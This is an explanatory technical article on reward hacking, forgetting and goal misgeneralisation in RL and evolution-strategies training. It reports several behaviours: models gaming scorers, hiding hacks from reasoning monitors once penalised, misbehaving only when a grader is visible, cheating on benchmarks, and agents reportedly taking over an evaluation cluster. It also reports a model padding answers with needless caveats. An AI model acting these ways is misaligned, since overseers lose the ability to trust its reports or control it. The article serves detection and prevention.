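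Under selection, a mutation has to produce a whole agent that uses a loophole before copying can spread it. In RL, a single random action can be enough for the agent to start learning the exploit. Suppose GRPO compares eight answers to a prompt, of which seven score 0 and one exploits the checker and scores 1. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the normalised advantage is +2.65 for the exploit and −0.38 for each of the others. The update strongly reinforces the exploit, so the next group of eight is more likely to contain a similar answer.

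An agent that copies an expert gains nothing by exploiting the simulator's fault, because it is trained only to match the recordings. If the expert never parks the cart, a good copy won't either. But it will copy the expert's bad habits, such as pushing too late. If the expert is a model that exploits its tests, the copy learns to exploit them too, although it never receives a reward. Engineers can also bring the problem back by keeping only the highest-scoring recordings, because they are then selecting by score.

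### Evolved shortcuts

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts from researchers whose experiments had gone off course.

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some of the creatures that evolved were tall towers that never moved. He then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started out lowest. Some scores rose almost tenfold, earned by creatures with a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

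In 1997, Robert Feldt worked on programs to stop aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Each program controlled the pressure on two drums that held the braking cable, and it scored higher when it put less mechanical stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They braked so violently that the force was too large a number for the simulator to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress.

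GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty programs, had to fix one that sometimes sorted numbers wrongly. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and the evolved version passed by always returning an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely the output matched a set of target files. One program deleted the files, which left nothing to compare, so the test gave a perfect score to every program in the population.

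In the fourth case, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted networks that learned from experience, during their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. They reassigned the objects at random in each generation, so that evolution could not build in the answers, and scored the networks on what they ate. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network only had to do the opposite of whatever had last been right.

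These 32 stories were chosen from 90 that researchers sent in, so they can't show how often such things happen. But Lehman and colleagues believe that a gap between the intended and the actual selection criterion is probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises its users. They also point out that experts miss these gaps because some solutions are so absurd that nobody thinks to forbid them. For example, one evolved design for an optical system met every formal requirement but included a lens over 20 metres thick.

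### Programs that fool the scoring function

AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose mutations, so it can find subtler loopholes than random changes to code would. In the study by Bäuerle and colleagues, 11 mathematicians ran over 2,300 experiments with it over three months, and reward hacking was a frequent reason for failure.

AlphaEvolve cannot edit the scoring function, but the function has to handle whatever a program returns. One mathematician reported a program that defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. If a scoring function counts points by taking the length of a list, it could count a thousand points in such a list when there are only ten. Other programs returned a type of data that the function did not expect and happened to get a high score because of how the function handled it.

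The interface included a critique agent, a language model that checked each experiment before the run began for loopholes the AlphaEvolve team had already seen and listed in its instructions. It was good at catching these common loopholes, which is useful when a run can last days, but new exploits still emerged regularly during evolution. One user said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that there is limited evidence of how well such tools work.

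The mathematicians dealt with exploits by using the first run to test the score. They ran a short experiment, examined the results, closed the loophole in the score and started again. They moved on to runs of several days only later.

### When a penalty hides the shortcut

Agents trained with RL exploit the same kind of loophole. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón*, Anthropic found in February 2026 that a reward meant to encourage honesty was training its Mythos Preview model to pile up warnings and caveats, because these raised its score. The company went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environment.

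Modern language models write out their reasoning before they answer and often mention there the shortcuts they take, so reading it seems a good way to detect them. But training that penalises the reasoning for mentioning shortcuts can teach a model to stop mentioning them while still taking them.

In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run with such pressure, which was not part of any production model. Over the run, features of the solutions that point to hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The use of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, so anyone who monitored the reasoning for such words would have thought that the problem was going away.

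Suppose the number of hacks rose in line with those features, so that for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to about 46, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth, from 89 to about 80.

In a comparable Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Pressure on the reasoning is therefore the likely cause, though the evidence is limited to this comparison. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported that penalising such thoughts left most of the misbehaviour in place and hid the intent.

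A model's responses can also omit its shortcuts without any such pressure. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, used RL to train models on questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded those wrong answers. After ordinary RL, 88% of responses followed the hint without mentioning it. When they first trained a model to state that a hint had influenced it, the figure after RL was 6%.

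Agents trained with RL need not hack their scores often. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives results from a benchmark by the startup Gray Swan, which gives agents chances to cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while several other companies' models had double-digit rates. But even an agent with a low rate can cheat regularly if it has enough chances. With 100 independent chances a day, it would cheat at least once on 55% of days at a rate of 0.8%, and on 98% of days at 4.1%.

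### Does ES exploit rewards less?

Qiu and colleagues argue that ES is inherently less prone to reward hacking than RL. Their evidence is an experiment in which they trained a seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model to give shorter answers, using a reward that was easy to exploit:

reward = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

Length here means the number of characters, and the reward does not depend on whether the answer is right. One of the two training questions was 3 + 5, with the target answer "8". Answering "7" or a single percent sign also gets the perfect reward of 0, while a correct sentence of 30 characters gets −29.

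The researchers trained the model for 1,000 updates with ES and with GRPO, running each setting four times. Both methods produced 30 answers to each training question per update. The researchers then tested each model on eight new questions, such as what the capital of France is, and collected 20 answers to each. They rescaled the rewards so that a perfect length counted as 1 and an error of 2,000 characters as 0.

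They also measured KL divergence, which shows how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. For each token in an answer, they divided the original model's probability by the trained model's to get r, then calculated r − ln r − 1. The result is 0 if the two probabilities are equal, and about 0.43 if training has raised the token's probability from 0.3 to 0.9. They used KL divergence as a stand-in for whether the model still answered questions properly, because the two are strongly correlated.

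The researchers tried eleven strengths of GRPO's optional penalty on KL divergence, including zero. ES had no such penalty. The table lists the settings with an average reward above 0.85, with standard deviations across runs.

| Training | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | in some runs |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | in some runs |
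| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | none |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | none |
| ES, noise scale 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | none |
| ES, noise scale 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | none |

Some GRPO runs with no penalty or a weak one produced models that answered in short strings of meaningless symbols. The averages exclude those runs, so the first two rows overstate GRPO's performance. A stronger penalty prevented the nonsense, but the right strength probably differs by task and has to be found by search. ES never produced nonsense, and its best setting matched GRPO's best reward with about half the KL divergence.

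ES was also more consistent. Qiu and colleagues say GRPO's rewards varied 15.5 times as much between runs, but this compares GRPO's most variable setting with ES's least variable one. Between the settings with the highest rewards, the ratio is just under 5.

### Why ES might resist a hack, and when it would not

One proposed reason is that RL tries out random tokens. GRPO generated 60,000 training answers per run (30 answers to each of two questions, 1,000 times). If the original model begins an answer with a stray symbol once in 10,000 attempts, about six of those answers will begin that way and get a high reward, even if training doesn't make the symbol more likely. An ES candidate always writes its most probable token, so it writes a stray symbol only if a change to the weights makes that symbol the most probable.

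The other reason is that ES looks for weights whose neighbours also score well. Suppose an honest policy scores 0.8, and so do its slightly altered copies. A hack scores 1, but the copies that lose the trick score only 0.2. If a share p of the copies keep it, the average around the hack is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.2

When 10% of the copies keep the trick, the hack's average score is 0.28, and ES will favour the honest policy. When 95% keep it, the average is 0.96, and ES will favour the hack. The two policies have equal averages when 75% of the copies keep the trick.

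Qiu and colleagues cite as evidence earlier work by Lehman, Chen and colleagues, in which ES found robust policies. This supports only half of the argument, because a hack can also be robust.

ES may not avoid the simplest hacks, because many of the evolved shortcuts look very robust. A creature that scores by being tall needs no controller, so no change to its weights can lower its score. The networks that exploited the alternation of food and poison had almost no connections for a mutation to damage, whereas a network that had learned to tell the objects apart would have had more. In the conciseness task, a model that answered "No" to everything would score very well, and small changes to its weights might make little difference.

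In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a three-billion-weight model on mathematics problems that contained a loophole, and tracked its real ability on a version of the test without the loophole. With ordinary RL, the training reward reached 0.9 within 50 steps, both approximate figures. They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which, like ES, favours weights that still do well after small changes, and gradient regularisation, which discourages large or unstable gradients. Their own method first trains the model briefly on clean examples, then restricts RL to the main directions in which that training moved the weights. The table gives the reward on the loophole-free test.

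| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Restriction to five clean directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

The preference for robust weights delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. This is only indirect evidence about ES, which averages over random changes and computes no gradient. Still, we would expect this result if the loophole had robust solutions that took longer to find. The restriction to clean directions worked much better, but it needs examples known to be free of the loophole. Deng and colleagues call their study preliminary.

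The conciseness result comes from one model, one reward and two training questions. ES was run 12 times across three noise scales. If one ES run in five led to a hack, all 12 would still be clean about 7% of the time. The experiment is a good reason to try ES when RL keeps leading to the same exploit, but an engineer who switches still has to check for hacks.

### Checks to run

The most useful safeguard is a second score that training never uses. It has to measure something the first score leaves out, because new test questions with the same flawed marking would reward the same trick. For example, it could check whether the sorting program's output contains the same numbers as its input, or whether the answers in the conciseness task are correct.

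Plotting the training reward and the hidden score during training shows when they separate. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, ordinary RL improved the model before it came to rely on the loophole, and the peak of 0.505 was not far below 0.541, the best result of any method. Stopping at that peak would have kept most of the benefit, but an engineer who watched only the training reward would have continued until the model could no longer solve the problems. Using the hidden score to decide when to stop or which model to keep makes it a target too, though a weak one, so the final evaluation needs a third score.

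Someone should also look at what the highest scorers do, because exploits collect among them. Krcah found the somersaults by watching the creatures, after their scores had looked like a great success. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve rarely read its programs, which could be over 1,000 lines long, and instead looked at pictures of the arrangements the programs produced. Sudden jumps to a perfect score are also worth checking, as are results that arrive much sooner than expected for a task of that difficulty. With a language model, the inspection has to cover its actions and output as well as its reasoning, because the reasoning may not mention the shortcut.

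A random sample is also useful, because a hack may appear in only a few episodes. If an agent hacks in 5% of episodes, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one case, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance.

Testing an agent in an altered environment can expose tricks that are hard to see. The alteration should keep the task the same but change a detail that a shortcut might depend on. Shuffling the food and poison would have exposed the alternation trick at once. In a physics simulator, a good test is to calculate the motion in smaller time steps. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots that slid along by vibrating, because with coarse time steps the simulator let their lowest parts sink into the ground and then pushed them out again. Smaller steps would stop this sliding but should leave a real gait working.

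The agent must also be unable to recognise the test. Charles Ofria once tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster by measuring each mutant in a separate test environment and removing any that outpaced its parent. The test always used the same inputs, so the organisms evolved to pass it by not reproducing when those inputs appeared. When Ofria randomised the inputs, the organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their reproduction. One that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent in the real environment.

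Language models can show the opposite pattern. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a study in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on faulty RL environments. The model behaved normally on requests unrelated to grading but misbehaved on similar requests when it could see that a grader was present. A realistic test without a visible grader would have missed the misbehavior, so it makes sense to run the same task with and without one.

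Several training runs with different random seeds are necessary because finding a loophole is partly luck. If a setting leads to a hack in a quarter of runs, a single run will miss it 75% of the time, four runs 32% and ten runs 6%. The number of hacked runs belongs in the results next to the averages, because leaving it out makes a method that often fails look as good as one that never does.

When a check finds an exploit, engineers should fix the environment or the score. For example, they can deny evolved programs permission to change the target files, and convert whatever the programs return into plain numbers before scoring it. They then have to rerun all the checks, because the next search may find another gap, as happened with Krcah's second score. Reviewers also need enough time. Xataka reports that Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments for about a month in April 2026 because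 it was building them faster than it could check them. More than 10% of the environments turned out to have some problem, and human reviewers had dismissed some genuine warnings as false alarms.

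## Checking what else training changed

Two models can solve the same share of Countdown puzzles without cheating and still differ in what else they can do. A language model uses the same weights for arithmetic, French grammar and refusing dangerous requests, so training that improves one ability can damage another. Researchers call such losses catastrophic forgetting. A pole controller that starts from random weights has no earlier abilities to lose, but a pre-trained model does, and its score on the trained task doesn't show whether it has lost them.

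Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves as well as make it forget facts. *CapTrack* (2026) tested several families of models after various kinds of fine-tuning and found particularly strong drift in robustness and default behaviour. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can also weaken safety behaviour. For example, a model fine-tuned for bookkeeping could get better at that task but refuse fewer harmful requests.

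### Old skills under ES and GRPO

Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on Countdown and tested versions saved during training on HellaSwag, where a model has to pick the most sensible continuation of a short passage. Under ES, Countdown accuracy almost stopped rising after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best level. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy held steady. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from their starting values as GRPO had. The evidence of forgetting comes from one model, one training task and one test of old skills.

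Hoy and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension in turn, with 100 ES updates per task. After each task, they tested the model's general knowledge (MMLU) and instruction following (IFEval), neither of which it was trained on.

| After training on | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO | IFEval, ES | IFEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
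| Nothing yet | 77.5% | 77.5% | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| Countdown | 77.0% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Mathematics | 76.2% | 77.5% | 82.6% | 80.6% |
| Chemistry | 74.6% | 78.0% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| Reading comprehension | 73.8% | 78.3% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

MMLU scores fell by 3.7 points under ES and rose by 0.8 under GRPO. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the standard error of a difference between two scores is at most about 0.5 points, and the loss under ES is far too large to come from the choice of questions. IFEval scores rose by 2.2 points under ES and fell by 1.3 under GRPO, but both changes could easily be chance because IFEval has only 541 prompts and a standard error of up to 2.4 points.

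ES was also worse than GRPO at keeping skills from earlier in the sequence. Over three runs with ES, average Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% just after Countdown training to 64.9% at the end, though the final figure varied a lot between runs. With GRPO, it went from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run with a three-billion-weight Llama model, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO.

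Accuracy changes only when a right answer turns wrong or a wrong one turns right. KL divergence also picks up smaller shifts. Hoy and colleagues measured how much each stage of training shifted the model's outputs on all four tasks, and calculated

drift ratio = average KL divergence on the other three tasks / KL divergence on the trained task

with both parts summed over the stages. A ratio of 0 would mean that training changed the outputs only on the trained task, and a ratio of 1 that it changed them just as much elsewhere. Over three runs, the ratio averaged 0.533 for ES and 0.228 for GRPO, with standard deviations of 0.407 and 0.108. The gap of 0.31 has a standard error of about 0.24, so these ratios are only weak evidence that ES drifts more. Single stages varied even more widely. Chemistry training under GRPO typically shifted the reading-comprehension outputs by about 0.04, but in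 one run it shifted them by 4.4.

### Why ES moves so far

Suppose the pole controller has a third weight, for a wind sensor, and trains indoors, where the sensor always reads zero. The third weight has no effect on the pushes. Backpropagation doesn't change it, because its gradient is an error times an input of zero. ES adds noise to it as to any other weight, but that noise doesn't affect the candidates' scores, so the score-weighted average of the noise is a small random number. The weight therefore takes a random step at every update, and nothing corrects the drift. Outdoors, the controller will react to wind in a way nobody intended.

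The size of these steps follows from the update rule. With z-scores, one update changes a weight by

(step size / N) × (z₁ε₁ + z₂ε₂ + … + z_Nε_N)

where N is the number of candidates. If the scores are unrelated to the noise, each term has a variance of z². The squares of N z-scores add up to N, so the whole sum has a variance of N, and the change in the weight has a variance of (step size)² / N. Adding this up over all the weights and updates gives the expected distance from the starting point:

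squared distance = (step size)² × weights × updates / N

Hoy and colleagues used a step size of 0.00075 and 30 candidates to train about 4 billion weights. After 100 updates, the formula gives 0.00075² × 4,000,000,000 × 100 / 30 = 7,500. The square root of that is 86.6, close to the measured distance of 87.28.

| Tasks completed | ES updates | Predicted ES distance | Measured ES distance | Measured GRPO distance |
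|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The formula fits without any information about the tasks because almost all of the movement is unrelated to them. In a separate run of 500 updates on one task, the squared distance grew almost perfectly linearly, at 96% of the predicted rate for the Qwen model and 102% for the Llama model. The main exceptions were the normalisation layers, small sets of weights that rescale signals inside the network. GRPO's distance, by contrast, levelled off within about 50 steps.

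ES and GRPO also change the weights in different patterns. In the Qwen model, about 88% of the weights changed by less than 0.00001 under GRPO, compared with 2 to 4% under ES. Hoy and colleagues also calculated the stable rank of the changes to each weight matrix, which is roughly the number of independent patterns they contain:

stable rank = sum of all squared changes / (largest stretch in any one direction)²

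A rank-one table, such as a single EGGROLL perturbation, has a stable rank of 1. The average stable rank was 60 to 103 for GRPO and about 1,100 for ES. You would expect the higher figure for ES if it adds unrelated random numbers everywhere.

Abdi and colleagues blame forgetting on the large size and low sparsity of the ES updates, but sparsity may have little to do with it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) traced the sparsity of RL updates in their experiments to a 16-bit number format that is too coarse to record very small changes. When they trained with 32-bit numbers, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

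### Why a long move can do little harm

In the experiments in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, though this was still only 2 to 4% of the length of the original weight vector. Performance also seems to change little when the weights move in most directions.

Hoy and colleagues checked this by averaging the weights of the two trained models in ES-to-GRPO ratios of 75:25, 50:50 and 25:75. If a region of bad weights lay between the two models, the mixtures would score worse than both. On all four tasks, each mixture scored close to or above the average of the two models' scores, weighted in the same ratio, even though ES and GRPO had changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions. Most likely, both methods made a small useful change, and ES also made large changes that don't affect performance on these tasks.

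But these directions are flat only for the trained tasks. The weight for the wind sensor is harmless indoors but may be harmful outdoors. Similarly, some changes that don't affect Countdown or chemistry must affect general knowledge, because the MMLU score dropped. Hoy and colleagues suggest that general skills hold roughly steady in a broad region around the original weights, then decline once the weights move far enough in any direction. Moving along the ES direction lowered scores on the held-out tests about as much as moving in a random direction. Moving along the GRPO direction lowered them more per unit of distance, but GRPO moved the weights only about a hundredth as far as ES did.

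Distance is therefore a poor measure of forgetting. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* trained three models on school mathematics and tested them on five other tasks: common sense, multi-step factual questions, Countdown, programming and graduate-level science. The table gives the average change from the original model in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

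| Model | ES, one attempt | GRPO, one attempt | ES, best of 32 | GRPO, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | +1.5 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Neither method caused broad forgetting here. GRPO did better with one attempt per problem, and ES did better with 32. The paper attributes the HellaSwag decline in Abdi and colleagues' experiment to overfitting on only 200 training examples. That is probably part of the cause, but the small training set cannot be the whole cause, because their GRPO run also used 200 examples and did not lead to forgetting.

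### Low drift in one experiment, high drift in another

In the conciseness experiment, Qiu and colleagues measured lower KL divergence under ES than under GRPO, and took this as a sign that the model had kept its earlier abilities. Results from the first stage of Hoy and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this. After Countdown training, the KL divergence on Countdown was 0.21 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO, and both models scored 77.0% on MMLU.

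The disagreement appears on other tasks, later in the sequence. Mathematics training shifted the chemistry outputs by 0.62 under ES and by 0.01 under GRPO. Qiu and colleagues measured KL divergence only on new questions of the kind they had trained on, so they would have missed a shift in an unrelated skill. They also used a larger model and trained it only to shorten its answers, rather than to learn four skills in a row.

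Based on training length alone, we would expect the opposite result. Qiu and colleagues trained for 1,000 updates, with step sizes of 0.0005 and 0.00075. With seven billion weights, their models would end up at distances of about 240 and 360 from the starting point according to the random-walk formula, well beyond the 173 that Hoy and colleagues measured. More updates mean more drift within one experiment, but a long run on an easy task can apparently change a model's outputs less than a shorter run on several harder tasks.

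### Supervised fine-tuning forgets more than RL

Training a model to copy labelled answers usually harms its performance on other tasks more than RL does. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task at a time, using either GRPO or correct answers written by a larger model. They then measured the average loss in performance on other tasks, including two sets of safety tests. The table gives these losses in percentage points, and a negative loss is a small improvement.

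| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
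| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised training on Countdown also made the Llama model worse at ordinary conversation. On a chat test, its answers beat GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons before training, 0% after supervised training and 42.0% after GRPO.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings to compare supervised learning and RL at equal skill on the new task. The models trained with RL still kept more of their old skills, both in language tasks and in controlling a simulated robot arm. The researchers' explanation is that RL reinforces answers the model already gives, whereas supervised labels may be answers it would hardly ever give.

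One experiment used a small network that had to respond to a picture of an even digit with any even digit. Suppose the original network responds to one picture with 2 with a probability of 60%, 4 with 29%, 8 with 1% and odd digits with 10%. RL can reach a perfect score by dropping the odd digits and scaling up the rest in proportion. If the supervised label is 8, supervised training pushes the network towards answering 8 every time. Both networks end up answering correctly every time, but the KL divergence from the original is ln(1/0.9) = 0.11 after RL and ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 after supervised training.

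In this small experiment, KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change accounted for 34 to 58%. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. The network forgot even less with supervised training than with RL when Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to its own answers. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, in a simplified mathematical model, supervised training on only new data drives the share of old behaviour to zero, while an RL-like objective preserves it.

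Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. Both groups studied only supervised learning and RL. The link may be even weaker for ES, because the random walk changes weights unrelated to the new task.

### Limiting the damage

According to the random-walk formula, several changes should reduce drift under ES. Stopping after a quarter of the updates halves the distance. Using four times as many candidates also halves it, but each update takes four times as many trials. Halving the step size and training for twice as many updates makes about the same progress on the task and halves the squared distance. Doubling the number of candidates instead has the same effect and takes the same total number of trials.

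Stopping early is the best-supported way to reduce forgetting. Abdi and colleagues could have stopped their ES run after 200 updates and kept nearly all of the Countdown gain. Hoy and colleagues avoided sharp losses on earlier tasks by training for 100 updates per task instead of 300, but made less progress on chemistry. The argument for larger populations is based only on the formula, since neither group tested whether they reduce forgetting.

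Engineers can also undo some of the weight changes after training. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* restored the original value of every weight that had changed by 0.0015 or less. This removed 78 to 93% of the changes and left accuracy on the trained task about the same. The test did not cover old skills, so it does not show whether resetting weights restores them.

A KL penalty is a common safeguard in RL, but Chen and colleagues found that models trained with GRPO forgot about as little without it, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. With ES, an engineer could subtract the same penalty from each candidate's score. The penalty should be calculated on a broad mix of prompts, because one calculated only on mathematics problems would miss a shift in chemistry answers.

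Changing the training data works well for reducing forgetting in supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, and trained it on the correct ones. It forgot little or nothing and did at least about as well on the new task as with ordinary supervised training. Training on answers that the original model had written once, before training began, did not prevent forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* found that mixing in pre-training data greatly reduces forgetting, and that a language model can generate similar text if the original data are unavailable. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) trains the model towards a target that moves gradually, which limits the KL divergence of each round.

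Tying the weights to their original values seems to work less well. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) taught a model new facts while using elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for old skills. At the best setting, the model learned 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on held-out facts fell from a peak of about 93% to 83%. With a stronger penalty, this accuracy ended at 87%, but the model learned only 44% of the new facts. With LoRA, which restricts training to low-rank changes to the weights, it ended at 81 to 83%. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models trained with LoRA forget less only to the extent that they also learn less.

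Whichever remedy engineers choose, they should test every saved version of the model on skills that training left out. The tests should cover any ability users would miss if it were lost, including ordinary conversation and refusing harmful requests. Testing refusals is especially important with ES, because the experiments on forgetting under ES measured knowledge, reasoning, programming and instruction following, but not safeguards.

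The tests also have to be large enough. At 80% accuracy, if the two versions of the model answer different questions, each must answer about 3,200 for a 2-point drop to equal two standard errors. Fewer questions are enough if both versions answer the same ones and we count the answers that changed. If 5% of answers go from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, about 800 questions are enough to detect the same drop.

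## Predicting and controlling behaviour in new situations

Agents eventually meet situations that nobody tested. A controller that always balances a pole on a level track may drop it on a sloping one, which is an obvious failure. It is more worrying when an agent keeps all its skill in the new situation but uses it to reach the wrong result. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They think it may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can bring about almost any bad outcome, while an incompetent one causes only accidents.

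### Reflexes, learners and agents with goals

A training record is most informative about an agent that works like a reflex. The pole controller with two fixed weights computes one push for each combination of angle and speed, so an engineer can calculate what it will do on a slope before building the slope. Nobody can work through a large frozen network by hand, but if it makes no random choices, the same input always produces the same output.

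This is no longer true if the agent goes on learning after deployment. An agent tested on release day may then behave differently a month later. How much this matters depends on how much learning can change the agent's behaviour. The damaged six-legged robot found a new way to walk, but it chose from about 13,000 gaits that its designers had already measured in simulation. Designers have no such list of possible behaviours for an agent that adjusts its own weights.

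Here, an agent pursues a goal if it reaches the same result by other means when the usual way is blocked. You can predict that a strong chess program will beat you even if you can't predict its next move. Knowing such an agent's goal is more useful than knowing its past actions. A frozen network, which no longer learns, can also pursue a goal.

Langosco and colleagues turn this into a test. They compare the probability of the agent's path if it were pursuing some goal with the probability if it were following an arbitrary rule. If the first probability is higher on average and the agent still earns little reward, its goal has misgeneralised. Suppose an agent on a grid takes six steps straight to a far corner. A rule that assigns a random direction to each square would produce this path with probability (1/4)⁶, or 1 in 4,096. If there are 20 equally likely goals, and an agent heading for that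 corner would take this path half the time, the probability is at least 1 in 40. The path is about 100 times more probable for an agent with a goal.

### Why one score fits several goals

Goals that earn the same reward in training fit the training record equally well. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

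More training levels of the same kind would not have shown whether the agent was heading for the coin or for the right-hand end. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every ordinary level, so an observer who starts out thinking them equally likely will still think so after 100,000 levels. Suppose the coin is then placed in the middle of a level, where an agent that wanted it would miss it 1% of the time and one heading for the end would miss it 90% of the time. A single miss would shift the odds to 90 to 1 in favour of the end.

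When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably, and randomizing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agents to collect coins placed anywhere.

Both experiments used RL. An evolutionary method might need misplaced coins in more than 2% of levels, because an agent that plays only one level has a 98% chance of getting an ordinary one, where ignoring the coin doesn't lower its score. Even if each agent played 100 levels, 13% of agents would never see a misplaced coin.

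The substitute goal can also be a colour or a type of object. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in training had favoured colour over shape. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests but earned reward only for opening the chests. Keys were scarce in training, so every key was worth picking up. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

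Further learning can sometimes correct an agent's goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised to the right goal when it kept learning in levels where the coins had been moved, without receiving any information about reward there.

### Language models and high scores

Training language models leaves a similar gap between doing a task well and getting a high score for it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. He discusses an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster that ran their evaluation. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the models had become focused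 on solving a cybersecurity test and tried to access information about the evaluation.

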